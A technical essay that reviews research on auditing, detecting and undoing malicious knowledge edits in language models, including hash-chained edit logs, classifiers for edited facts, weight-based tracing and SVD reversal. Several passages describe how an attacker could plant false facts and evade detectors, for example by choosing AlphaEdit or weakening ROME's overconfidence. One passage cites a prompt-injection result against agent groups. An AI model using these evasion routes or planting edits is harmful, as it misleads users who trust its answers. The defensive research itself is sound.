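An operator who edits their own model has the original weights and decides who may change them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that links each technical change to the person who approved it. In one scenario, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, but this information is often scattered across emails and software logs.

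For a single knowledge edit, the record could look like this (the hashes are made up):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject and relation | Germany, has as chancellor |
| Old object | Olaf Scholz |
| New object | Friedrich Merz |
| Source and date | Bundestag report of the vote, 6 May 2025 |
| Requested by | Editor on the news desk |
| Approved by | Second editor, after reading the source |
| Hash of weights before | 3f9a… |
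| Hash of weights after | b71c… |
| Expiry | 6 May 2026, unless someone confirms the fact again |

The log also has to resist tampering. A common method is to compute a hash for each record $R_i$ together with the hash of the previous entry:

$$h_i = H(R_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. Anyone who alters an old record changes its hash and all the later ones. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

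If an employee edits the weights without permission, the model's hash no longer matches the last "after" entry in this record, and the server can refuse to load the model. The approval rule stops one employee from both requesting and approving a false edit, but two employees working together can still do it. Expiry limits how long an outdated fact, or a false one that nobody noticed, stays in use.

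Suppose instead that an employee gets approval to name Friedrich Merz as chancellor but inserts another name. The "after" hash will match, because the employee computed it from the altered weights. To catch this, a second person can apply the approved edit to the "before" weights and compare the results. This check works only if the editing software produces identical output every time, and Liu and Tsai's experience with quantisation suggests that operators shouldn't assume this across different machines. Asking the model who is chancellor would reveal the wrong name, but not a second false edit made at the same time.

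The record cannot expose a false edit if an attacker has changed the page that both editors read, because the edit still arrives with a valid source, an honest approval and matching hashes. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured a similar failure in groups of AI agents, where one agent extracts a task's requirements and signs them for the others. With gpt-oss-20b, a line injected before signing raised the rate of unsafe actions from 11.1% to 63.9%. The signed requirements were corrupt in all 23 unsafe cases. The paper recommends taking requirements from authenticated input or checking them before signing. For a knowledge edit, the second editor should therefore look for independent confirmation instead of opening the same link.

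Reviewing edits one at a time can also miss the damage they do together. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) gave models a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits, and to 2.9% with another editor, AlphaEdit. This was a stress test, since real searches don't always return all three kinds of document. Still, an operator should test the whole model regularly, even if each edit was true and properly approved.

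Hashes of the weights also cannot detect in-context edits, which do not change the weights. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose that operators also keep versions of prompts and document indexes, and record who changed them.

### Withdrawing an edit

A reviewer can search a readable external memory for every claim about Germany and delete any that are false. A weight edit is a matrix of numbers, so the log is the only readable record of its intended effect.

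Weight edits also interact. Suppose an operator edits the same matrix twice, adding $\Delta_1$ and then $\Delta_2$. The second edit makes the matrix return the value $v_2$ for the key $k_2$, taking the first edit into account. If the operator later subtracts $\Delta_1$, the result is

$$(W + \Delta_2)\,k_2 = v_2 - \Delta_1 k_2.$$

The error $\Delta_1 k_2$ is small when the two subjects have very different keys, but it can be large when the keys are similar. After withdrawing one edit, the operator has to retest the related edits. Alternatively, the operator can restore the weights from before the first edit and reapply every edit that should stay.

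*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that lets users request edits in ordinary language. A small language model turns each request into a fact triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The system then searches a knowledge graph, a database of such triples, for an entry with the same subject and relation but a different object. If it finds one, it undoes the earlier edit by subtracting the weight change it stored for that edit, then applies the new one.

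Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to prevent attacks with toxic knowledge, but OneEdit doesn't check whether the new object is true. The latest request overrides earlier ones, so an attacker only has to submit a false edit after the correct one. Their tests used invented facts, which the system inserted in more than 95% of cases when one user made the edits. OneEdit's contribution to security is a quick way to remove a malicious edit after someone else has identified it. Zhang and colleagues describe its security as rudimentary.

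An external memory can also keep a record of its earlier contents. In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024), each stored fact has a dated history of when it was true or false. When a new document arrives, a language model classifies it as supporting or contradicting the related facts. For example, news that Mary has lost her warehouse job adds a "false" entry to the history of "Mary works in a warehouse" and leaves the old entry visible. A reviewer can reverse the change, but a false document about Mary would update the history in the same way.

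A false fact is harder to delete if the system has already used it to write other memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, found that most provenance records are plain logs that don't show which memories came from which. An operator who deletes a false fact may therefore leave behind memories derived from it.

### Checking whether the edit is true

None of these records replaces checking the claim itself. Some recent papers on knowledge editing recommend such checks, including *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which calls for verification and oversight in real deployments. But no published experiment appears to have tested a system that fact-checks proposed edits and rejects the false ones before applying them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) includes a test called fact-checking, but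 it measures whether the edited model accepts the new statement as true, so a successful edit passes even if the statement is false.

The closest experiments concern edits to public reference works. *HelloFresh* (2024) gave language models a Wikipedia paragraph, a proposed change and material from relevant web pages, and asked whether editors should accept the change. Trokhymovych and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, worked with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. Their system turns each edit into text, and a language model estimates whether it is vandalism. They report that it outperformed the system Wikidata was using. Its input closely resembles a knowledge edit request, but a malicious edit that names a plausible politician as chancellor and includes a reference may not look like vandalism.

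Checking a knowledge edit requires evidence from outside the model being edited, because the model may be out of date. A model trained before May 2025, for example, would reject an edit naming Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor and approve one naming Olaf Scholz. *Attacks by Content* (2025) outlines a checking process for AI agents, which would collect evidence about both the claim and the reliability of its source before deciding what to believe. The paper adds that agents need a rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory. For an operator, the safest rule is to leave the model unchanged and pass the request to a person, although this delays true corrections on the day the news breaks.

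## Can a classifier recognise an edited fact?

Someone who downloads a model without its original version or an honest list of edits can still ask it who the chancellor of Germany is and record how it computes the answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* turns this into the task of classifying whether a fact that an edited model outputs comes from the original training or from a later edit.

The classifier's verdict doesn't show whether a fact is true. One sample edit in the paper, from zsRE, teaches the model that the footballer Andrea Guatelli played as a goalkeeper. This is correct, but a good detector should still flag it, just as it should flag the change from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. Distinguishing corrections from lies requires other evidence. If an operator already knows that an answer is false, the verdict can help them decide whether to look for bad training data or for someone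 who tampered with the weights.

### From a question to a verdict

The experiment used four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN), two models (GPT-J and GPT-2 XL) and two datasets (zsRE and CounterFact). Each of the 16 combinations began with 1,000 edits. ROME and MEND made one edit at a time, while MEMIT and MALMEN made all 1,000 at once. Only the edits that also worked on a paraphrase stayed in the test. Detection then goes as follows:

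1. Ask the edited model a paraphrase of the question, since a defender wouldn't know the attacker's exact prompt. If the edit used "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the test might use "The city where the Eiffel Tower is located is".
2. Record the last layer's hidden state for the final token of the question. By that point, the model has combined the information about the subject and the relation.
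3. Record the 1,000 highest probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens.
4. Feed both sets of numbers to a classifier that answers "edited" or "unedited".

The classifier is AdaBoost, a standard method from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers, in this case decision trees. It trains them one after another, and each new tree gives more weight to the examples that the previous one got wrong. The trees then vote. In the version that Li, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tree $t$ gets a vote of

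$$\alpha_t = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is its weighted error rate. A tree that errs 10% of the time gets a vote of 2.2, and one that errs 40% of the time gets only 0.4.

AdaBoost learned from just 126 examples, half of them edited. The number was this small because MALMEN made only 127 successful CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, and about half of those had to be kept for testing. Every other combination of editing method, dataset and model used the same number of examples to keep the comparisons fair.

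As a control, classifiers were trained on the same facts with readings from the unedited models. These classifiers did no better than chance, so the edits can't be detected from the questions alone.

### Why planted facts stand out

ROME usually raises the new object's probability too far, so the model assigns a much higher probability to the planted fact than to the facts it learned in training. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, using 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. Before editing, the model gave the original object an average probability of 4.5%. After editing, it gave the planted object an average of 87% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT.

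Holmov and colleagues trace this confidence to attention. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the MLP pushes towards the planted object about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushes towards the original. Attention in later layers picks up this signal and overrides what the model learned in training. They suggest that detectors may recognise this shared pattern, but they didn't test one.

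A layer-by-layer test in *Has this Fact been Edited?* fits their account. A simple classifier given hidden states from one layer at a time began to beat chance only at about the edited layer. Detection then improved in later layers before weakening slightly at the end. For ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the F1 score was 90% at the second-to-last layer and 85% at the last. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged facts that were edited, and recall, the share of edited facts that were flagged.) The main experiment uses the last layer, so its classifier performs somewhat worse than it could.

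The hypernetwork editors leave a weaker signal for a classifier to detect. MEND makes the model more confident about unedited facts as well as edited ones, which narrows the difference between them. MALMEN raises the probability of its planted facts only a little.

### Scores by editor

These are the F1 scores of the full classifier, in per cent:

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
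|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

The lower F1 scores are worse than they look, because a detector that flagged every fact would score 66.7%. Half of the test facts are edited, so its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. On CounterFact, the classifier scores below 66.7% at detecting MEND edits in both models. Its precision and recall for those edits in GPT-J imply that it was right about 60% of the time.

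When the classifier uses the probabilities without the hidden states, its F1 score for detecting MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact rises to 76.5%. The paper takes such results as a sign that probabilities are the more robust feature. The classifier labels more facts correctly this way, but it wrongly flags about 55% of the unedited ones, far too many for it to be useful to an auditor.

More training data did not make MEND edits as easy to detect as ROME edits. A classifier using only probabilities needed just ten training examples to reach an F1 score of 94.5% on ROME edits to GPT-J with zsRE. On MEND edits in the same setting, it scored 84.2% with 50 examples and 82.3% with 300.

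The choice of unedited facts may also inflate the results. Before editing, GPT-J scored only 28% on the zsRE questions, and the paper doesn't describe limiting the unedited facts to ones the model knew. If those facts come from the same set of questions, the classifier is mostly separating confident planted answers from unsure guesses. A real auditor would also ask about things the model knows well, such as the capital of France, and the model's high confidence in those answers would not indicate tampering.

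A harder test in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. It pairs each edited fact with an unedited one that has the same object, such as the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin and the true claim that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on zsRE, the F1 score fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. Recall stayed at about 91%, so the whole drop came from false alarms. By my arithmetic, the classifier flagged nearly two thirds of the unedited facts as edited.

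### Other versions of the model and other data

So far, the classifier has trained on known edits in the same model it tests. Someone who downloads a suspicious news summariser has no known edits to train one on. But if the summariser's base model is public, they can edit a copy of that model, train a classifier on those edits and apply it to the summariser.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* tested this on public versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL that were edited after being fine-tuned to follow instructions, as would happen in the attack with a news summariser. For ROME edits on zsRE, F1 fell from 96.6% on the original GPT-2 XL to 95.0% on the tuned version, and from 98.0% to 91.1% for GPT-J. Scores for MALMEN edits held steady or rose slightly.

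The paper calls this performance on par with the original setting. That is fair for F1, but the seven-point drop on GPT-J obscures a large rise in false alarms. Precision fell from 98.6% to 87.1%. If this test set was also balanced, the classifier wrongly flagged about 14% of unedited facts, up from about 1.4%.

A stricter test changed the dataset as well as the model version. Classifiers learned from edits in one dataset and faced edits from the other:

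| Editor and model | Trained on CounterFact, tested on zsRE | Trained on zsRE, tested on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| MALMEN, GPT-J | 63.7 | 25.9 |
| MALMEN, GPT-2 XL | 62.1 | 6.8 |

A classifier trained only on zsRE still recognises ROME and MEMIT edits, but it misses most MALMEN edits. Its F1 score for MALMEN is 6.8%, which means it caught at most 7% of the edits, given equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. The paper's explanation is that MALMEN changes the probabilities so gently that the traces differ between datasets. This is the most worrying result for a defender, because an attacker chooses both the editing method and the facts.

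### When edits are rare

Half of the facts in these tests are edited. In a real model almost none would be, so an alarm would be less likely to indicate an actual edit. The paper doesn't calculate how much less likely, but its best result includes the numbers needed to do so.

The test set for ROME on GPT-J with zsRE has 1,626 facts, of which 813 are edited. A recall of 97.4% means that the classifier caught 792 of the edits. A precision of 98.6% means that those 792 correct alarms came with about 11 false ones, so it wrongly flagged 11 of the 813 unedited facts, or 1.4%. In general, if $p$ is precision and $r$ is recall on a balanced set, the false-alarm rate is

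$$f = \frac{r\,(1-p)}{p},$$

and if a share $\pi$ of all facts is edited, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose an auditor asks a model about 100,000 facts, 100 of which an attacker has edited. The classifier catches 97 of the edits but also flags about 1,380 untouched facts, so only about 7% of the facts it flags were edited. Because the test produced so few false alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

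The same calculation gives worse results in other settings (all figures in per cent):

| Setting | Edits caught | Unedited facts flagged | Real alarms if one fact in 1,000 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J, zsRE | 97.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| ROME, GPT-J, CounterFact | 90.2 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| ROME, tuned GPT-J, zsRE | 95.5 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, zsRE | 89.8 | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| MALMEN, GPT-J, zsRE | 75.3 | 23.0 | 0.3 |

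The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If an attacker planted a single falsehood, one of nearly 1,400 alarms would be real in the best case.

A detector with these error rates can still save work. In the first row, an auditor has to look up about 1,480 facts instead of 100,000, and those include nearly all the edits. The detector helps more if the auditor starts from a short list. If one of 50 politically useful claims is false and the error rates stay the same, an alarm is real about 59% of the time. Requiring a clearer majority among AdaBoost's trees before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more edits. The paper reports only one setting, so its results don't show how large either effect would be.

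### An editor the classifier has not seen

All these results assume that the defender knows which editor the attacker used, because each classifier was trained and tested on edits from the same editor. *Has this Fact been Edited?* lists this among its limitations. In May 2026, Mao and colleagues studied a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but they conclude that such detectors need training for each method and "do not generalize well to unseen editing strategies". They don't say in their discussion how much accuracy drops.

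If a defender trained one classifier for each known editor and investigated every fact that any of them flagged, the false alarms would add up. Four classifiers that each flag 1.4% of unedited facts would together flag up to 5.5%, and the ones for MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN are much less accurate than that. Someone who writes a new editor would still have a good chance of evading all four.

An attacker may not need a new editor to evade the classifier. If detection relies on the model's excessive confidence in edited facts, they could stop ROME's optimisation as soon as the false answer becomes the most probable one. The model might then give the false answer less reliably when the question is paraphrased, but the edit would look more like ordinary knowledge. Neither paper tests an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

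### Newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and the evidence on later models is indirect. When Holmov and colleagues repeated their measurement on LLaMA-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024, ROME raised the average probability eightfold, from 0.0025% to 0.02%. But the increase was small relative to the variation between facts (0.34 standard deviations, compared with 3.78 in GPT-2 XL). Such a weak signal would be much harder for a classifier to use.

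I'm not sure how reliable these figures are. A model would almost never answer with a word that has a probability of 0.02%, so the measurement may have missed the token that LLaMA-3.2 actually produces.

Li and colleagues' results give some reason to think that edits aren't inherently harder to detect in newer models. Their classifiers sort facts by type of edit, including "unedited", so the scores aren't directly comparable with those above. On edits made by a form of fine-tuning, AdaBoost reached an F1 score of about 62% on Llama 3.1, 65% on Qwen2.5 and 55% on GPT-2 XL. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached 84%, 77% and 82% respectively using the same hidden states. AdaBoost may therefore be a poor choice of classifier, and some of the weak results for MEND and MALMEN might improve with a different one.

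They also report that their classifiers can identify edits from unknown sources, which seems to contradict Mao and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, since an unknown source may use a known editing method.

### What the defender needs to start with

The full classifier needs hidden states, and therefore access to the weights, but probabilities alone often work nearly as well, and the ten highest are usually enough. Using ten instead of 1,000 lowered F1 by 0.4 points for ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, but by 9.4 points for MALMEN edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. A customer could therefore test a remote service that returns the ten highest probabilities. Training the classifier is harder, because it requires known edits in the same model or a closely related one, and the customer of a private model can't make any.

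Like any other method that questions the model, the classifier depends on someone asking about the right fact. Youssef and colleagues call it "highly impractical" to assume that a defender has a list of possibly edited facts, and their own method for tracing edits starts from the weights instead.

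## Can the weights alone reveal an edit and undo it?

In their ICLR 2026 paper on tracing and reversing edits, Youssef and colleagues give the defender only the weights of an edited model, without the original version of the edited matrix or a list of suspect facts. They aim to identify the object that the attacker planted and to make the model give its original answer again. In most of their experiments, they use ROME to plant one false CounterFact statement at a time.

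### Reading the planted answer

People normally keep a model's weights fixed and vary the input. EditScope, the tracing method, keeps the input fixed and varies one matrix:

1. Add five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and give each a random vector. These tokens are the input every time and only stand in for a question.
2. Take one of 600 edited matrices, each with a different planted fact, and put it in the edited layer.
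3. Run the model on the five tokens. If the edit made Google the creator of the Apple A5 chip, the correct output is "Google".
4. Adjust the other weights in one layer to make that output more probable, but leave the edited matrix alone. Then continue with the next matrix.

After this training, the defender inserts the suspicious matrix and reads the model's output. The 600 training edits covered 20 relations, such as "was born in". Youssef and colleagues tested EditScope on 300 other edits from those relations and on 330 edits from 11 new ones. The table gives the share of planted objects that it named correctly, in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

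| Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

They attribute these scores mainly to the excessive probability that ROME gives the planted object, which they call overfitting.

Results with other editors fit this explanation. EditScope identified more than 99% of the objects planted by MEND. It identified 91% of those planted by MEMIT on Qwen2.5, but only 66% on Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit, it identified only 1.9% on GPT2-XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. AlphaEdit is a locate-and-edit method that restricts each update so that it barely affects existing knowledge, and it overfits less. An attacker can therefore avoid EditScope by using AlphaEdit.

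The method also needs a clean copy of the model, because each training matrix contains only one edit. A defender who has only the suspicious weights would have to make the training edits on top of the malicious one, and the paper doesn't test whether EditScope still works in that case. None of the training matrices are unedited, so EditScope has not learned to detect that there was no edit. It would presumably name an object for an unedited model too.

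Even a correct answer gives only the object of the edited fact. To recover the relation, Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. With five possible relations, the classifier was right 90% of the time on GPT2-XL and 79% on Llama 3. With 30 relations, its accuracy was 65% and 27%, compared with about 4% for guessing. From the object and relation together, an auditor might learn that someone planted "Google" as the creator of a product, but not which product.

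### Taking a matrix apart

The reversal method needs no training. It relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

- The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and $r$ is the rank of the matrix.
- The vectors $v_i$ are input directions. They have length one and are at right angles to one another.
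- The vectors $u_i$ are output directions with the same properties.

Each piece measures how far an input points along $v_i$, multiplies that by $\sigma_i$, and adds the corresponding amount of $u_i$ to the output. Engineers often compress a matrix by keeping the largest pieces. A bottom-rank approximation does the opposite and drops the $k$ largest:

$$\tilde{M}^{(r,k)} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

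Youssef and colleagues reason that an edit has to be strong to override what the model learned. If so, the edit should lie mostly in the largest pieces of the edited weights, and the original answer may survive in the rest.

A toy example shows how this works. Suppose that a matrix stores one fact about each of three subjects, whose keys are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The position of the largest number in the output is the answer. The original matrix is the identity, so subject 1 gets answer 1, subject 2 gets answer 2 and subject 3 gets answer 3. An attacker then changes the answer for subject 1 by putting a 6 in row 2, column 1:

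$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for subject 1 is now $(1, 6, 0)$, which means answer 2. The singular values of $W'$ are about 6.16, 1 and 0.16. Dropping the largest piece leaves

$$\tilde{W}' \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.026 & -0.158 & 0 \\ -0.004 & 0.026 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for subject 1 is now about $(0.026, -0.004, 0)$. The original answer ranks first again, but its signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.026 because the largest piece contained most of the original value as well as the edit. Subject 2 was not edited, but its signal is also weaker. Its output is about $(-0.158, 0.026, 0)$, so the right answer still ranks first but is just as faint. In a real model, other layers also contribute to the answer, which may be why a faint signal is often enough.

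Suppose the original matrix had a 10 in the bottom-right corner instead of a 1. The largest piece would then belong to subject 3. Dropping it would delete an unedited fact and leave the edit in place, so the defender would have to drop a second piece to remove the edit.

### Reversal in real models

Real models differ in how closely the largest piece matches the edit. Youssef and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several of the largest pieces.

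They then tried to reverse 310 ROME edits in each model, dropping up to 15 pieces. An edit counts as reversed if the model's next token matches the one that the original model gave, and it survives if the next token is still the planted one (all figures except $k$ in per cent):

| Model | Reversed with $k=1$ | Best result | $k$ for best result | Edits surviving at that $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
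| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

In the remaining cases, the model gives neither answer. Some of these answers are harmless, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player" for David Beckham. Others replace one falsehood with another. Llama 3 originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship, and the edit changed this to Belgium. After the reversal, the model gave the United States.

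The best results on GPT2-XL go beyond the top answer. For each edited prompt, Youssef and colleagues compared the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the repaired model's probabilities $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. With $k=15$, the average fell from 6.04 to 0.01 on GPT2-XL, from 10.07 to 0.60 on Llama 3, and from 8.99 to 1.53 on Qwen2.5. These figures cover only the edited prompts. Since models can go on making wrong decisions after a correction restores the fact, a repaired model also needs testing on tasks that depend on it.

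### How much to remove

Youssef and colleagues found the best $k$ by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which their defender doesn't have, and they give no rule for choosing $k$ without them. This hardly matters for ROME, because dropping 15 pieces in every model gives results within about 1.3 points of the best.

It matters a lot for other editors, which change five or six matrices each. The defender then has to drop pieces from all of them. These are the best results for single edits:

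| Editor and model | Pieces in each matrix | Pieces dropped | Edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 1,600 | 1 | 74 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 54 | 75 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 33 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1,600 | 475 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 2,162 | 64 |

Dropping three pieces instead of one cuts the reversal rate for MEND on GPT2-XL from 74% to 20%. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, however, the defender has to discard more than half of each edited matrix. No single setting suits all of these editors, and the defender may not know which one the attacker used. Someone who already suspects a particular answer can increase $k$ until that answer changes, but the method was meant to work without knowing which question to check.

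Large batches of edits are sometimes harder to reverse. After MEMIT made 1,000 edits at once, the best reversal rates were 67% on Mistral-7B, 59% on GPT-J and 47% on Qwen2.5. Reversal worked about as well on AlphaEdit batches as on single AlphaEdit edits, with rates of 81% on GPT2-XL and 63% on Llama 3. Making the 1,000 edits in ten rounds of 100 gave similar results to making them all at once.

Dropping pieces doesn't single out malicious edits. If an operator has corrected 999 facts and an attacker has planted one falsehood, the method removes corrections along with the falsehood. It would undo a correct update of Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz as readily as it would remove a false edit naming a losing candidate.

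### Damage to everything else

To check for side effects, Youssef and colleagues gave Llama 3 six standard language tests after ROME edits and again after dropping 15 pieces. The scores were about the same, and the researchers conclude that reversal does no harm.

The test supports a narrower conclusion. It compares repaired models with edited ones, so it can't show whether repair restores the original model's performance. The paper also doesn't report testing whether neighbouring facts survive the reversal. The models in this test had lost 15 pieces out of 4,096, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, where the best setting removed 2,162.

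Another of their experiments suggests that removal has some side effects even in an unedited model. They gave models the openings of 100 Wikipedia passages, dropped between 0 and 15 pieces, and counted how many different five-token continuations each passage produced. If removal had no effect, the count would always be one. With unedited weights, it averaged 1.37 for GPT-J and 1.36 for Llama 3.

With edited weights, the averages rose to 2.46 and 1.84, and Youssef and colleagues propose using this difference to tell whether someone has edited a matrix. The method works with any ordinary text, so an auditor doesn't need to know which facts to suspect. But the paper reports averages and not error rates, so it's unclear how many unedited models would fail the test. It also doesn't test models with ordinary fine-tuning, the kind an auditor would mostly find on a public platform.

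A second sign of editing is that the columns of the edited matrix can become more alike. This happens in the GPT models because ROME adds a multiple of one vector to every column, and more than 80% of these additions point the same way. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between columns rises from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, about half of the additions point each way, and the similarity does not rise significantly.

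### What survives under an edit

Undoing an edit can recover the original answer only if the model still stores it. In May 2026, Holmov and colleagues argued that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place but stop the model from outputting it. Their measurements suggested that every edit overrides the old answer through later attention layers. If so, one way of blocking the edit's signal might work for many different facts.

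To test this, they trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry deletes the weights where the mask has a zero and keeps the rest:

$$W_{\text{masked}} = W' \odot K, \qquad K_{ab} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The same mask $K$ had to work for every edit. Training had three goals:

- the original object should become clearly more probable than the planted one;
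- the mask should delete no more than about 10% of the weights;
- the model's other predictions should stay close to those of the original model.

For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used one batch of 1,000 edits for training and another for testing, and masked only one of the edited layers. The table shows the test results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

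| Editor and model | Weights deleted (%) | Original object beats planted one (%) | Top answer matches original (%) | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
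| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The same ROME masks also worked on 1,000 edits from ten relations absent from training. The original object ranked above the edited one in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59% on the newer LLaMA-3.2.

Different edits therefore share a weakness. The masks also remove the unusual attention signal and leave the later MLP layers working much as before, which fits the account of suppressed facts. Holmov and colleagues say that reversing MEMIT edits with the masks does no substantial damage. That seems to understate the effect on LLaMA-3.2, where masking raised perplexity to about 32% above the original model's.

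ROME leaves every other layer alone, and those layers may supply the old answer once something disrupts the edit, so the experiment doesn't show that the edited matrix still contains an intact copy of each old fact. A cruder disruption, deleting the largest 40% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix or 50% in LLaMA-3.2's, also made the original object win in about 90% of cases, without any training. The source of a recovered answer matters little to a defender, but uncertainty about it makes a high reversal rate weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

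Training a mask requires known edits and the outputs of the original model. A defender who has the original weights can more simply copy the old matrix back. This removes the edit completely, but it also removes any legitimate fine-tuning of that matrix. A mask trained on a public base model might preserve more of the fine-tuning in a republished version of that model, though nobody appears to have tried this.

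Holmov and colleagues also propose using the mask to lock a model against editing. With the mask active during the edit, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This could hinder someone who edits a model through software that its owner controls. It wouldn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights, who can remove the mask before editing.

### What a comparison with the original reveals

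If the original weights are available, subtracting them from the new ones can reveal whom or what an edit was about. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an attack on privacy. If a company edits its model to remove someone's phone number and publishes the new version, an outsider with both versions can work out whose number the company tried to remove. An auditor can use the same calculation to find a malicious edit.

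For a single ROME edit, the difference between the two matrices is $\Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$, where $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject and $C$ describes how keys are distributed in general. Multiplying by $C$ cancels its inverse:

$$\Delta W\, C = \Lambda\, k_*^T.$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of $k_*$, so the auditor has the subject's key, except for its scale. The auditor then runs the original model on candidate names, each in a stock sentence such as "The mother tongue of {name} is", and records their keys. The name whose key points in the same direction as $k_*$ is the edited subject. The auditor doesn't need the attacker's wording, because a key depends mainly on the name. In a left-to-right model, words after the name can't affect its key, and Sun and colleagues found that changing the words before it has little effect.

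The auditor needs an estimate of $C$, but a rough one is enough. For MEMIT edits, an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from the usual 100,000.

With $N$ edits in one batch, the difference generally has rank $N$, which tells the auditor how many facts changed. SVD of $\Delta W\,C$ then gives $N$ input directions. If $V_N$ is the matrix with these directions as its columns, each candidate key $k$ gets the score

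$$\rho = \frac{\|V_N^T k\|}{\|k\|},$$

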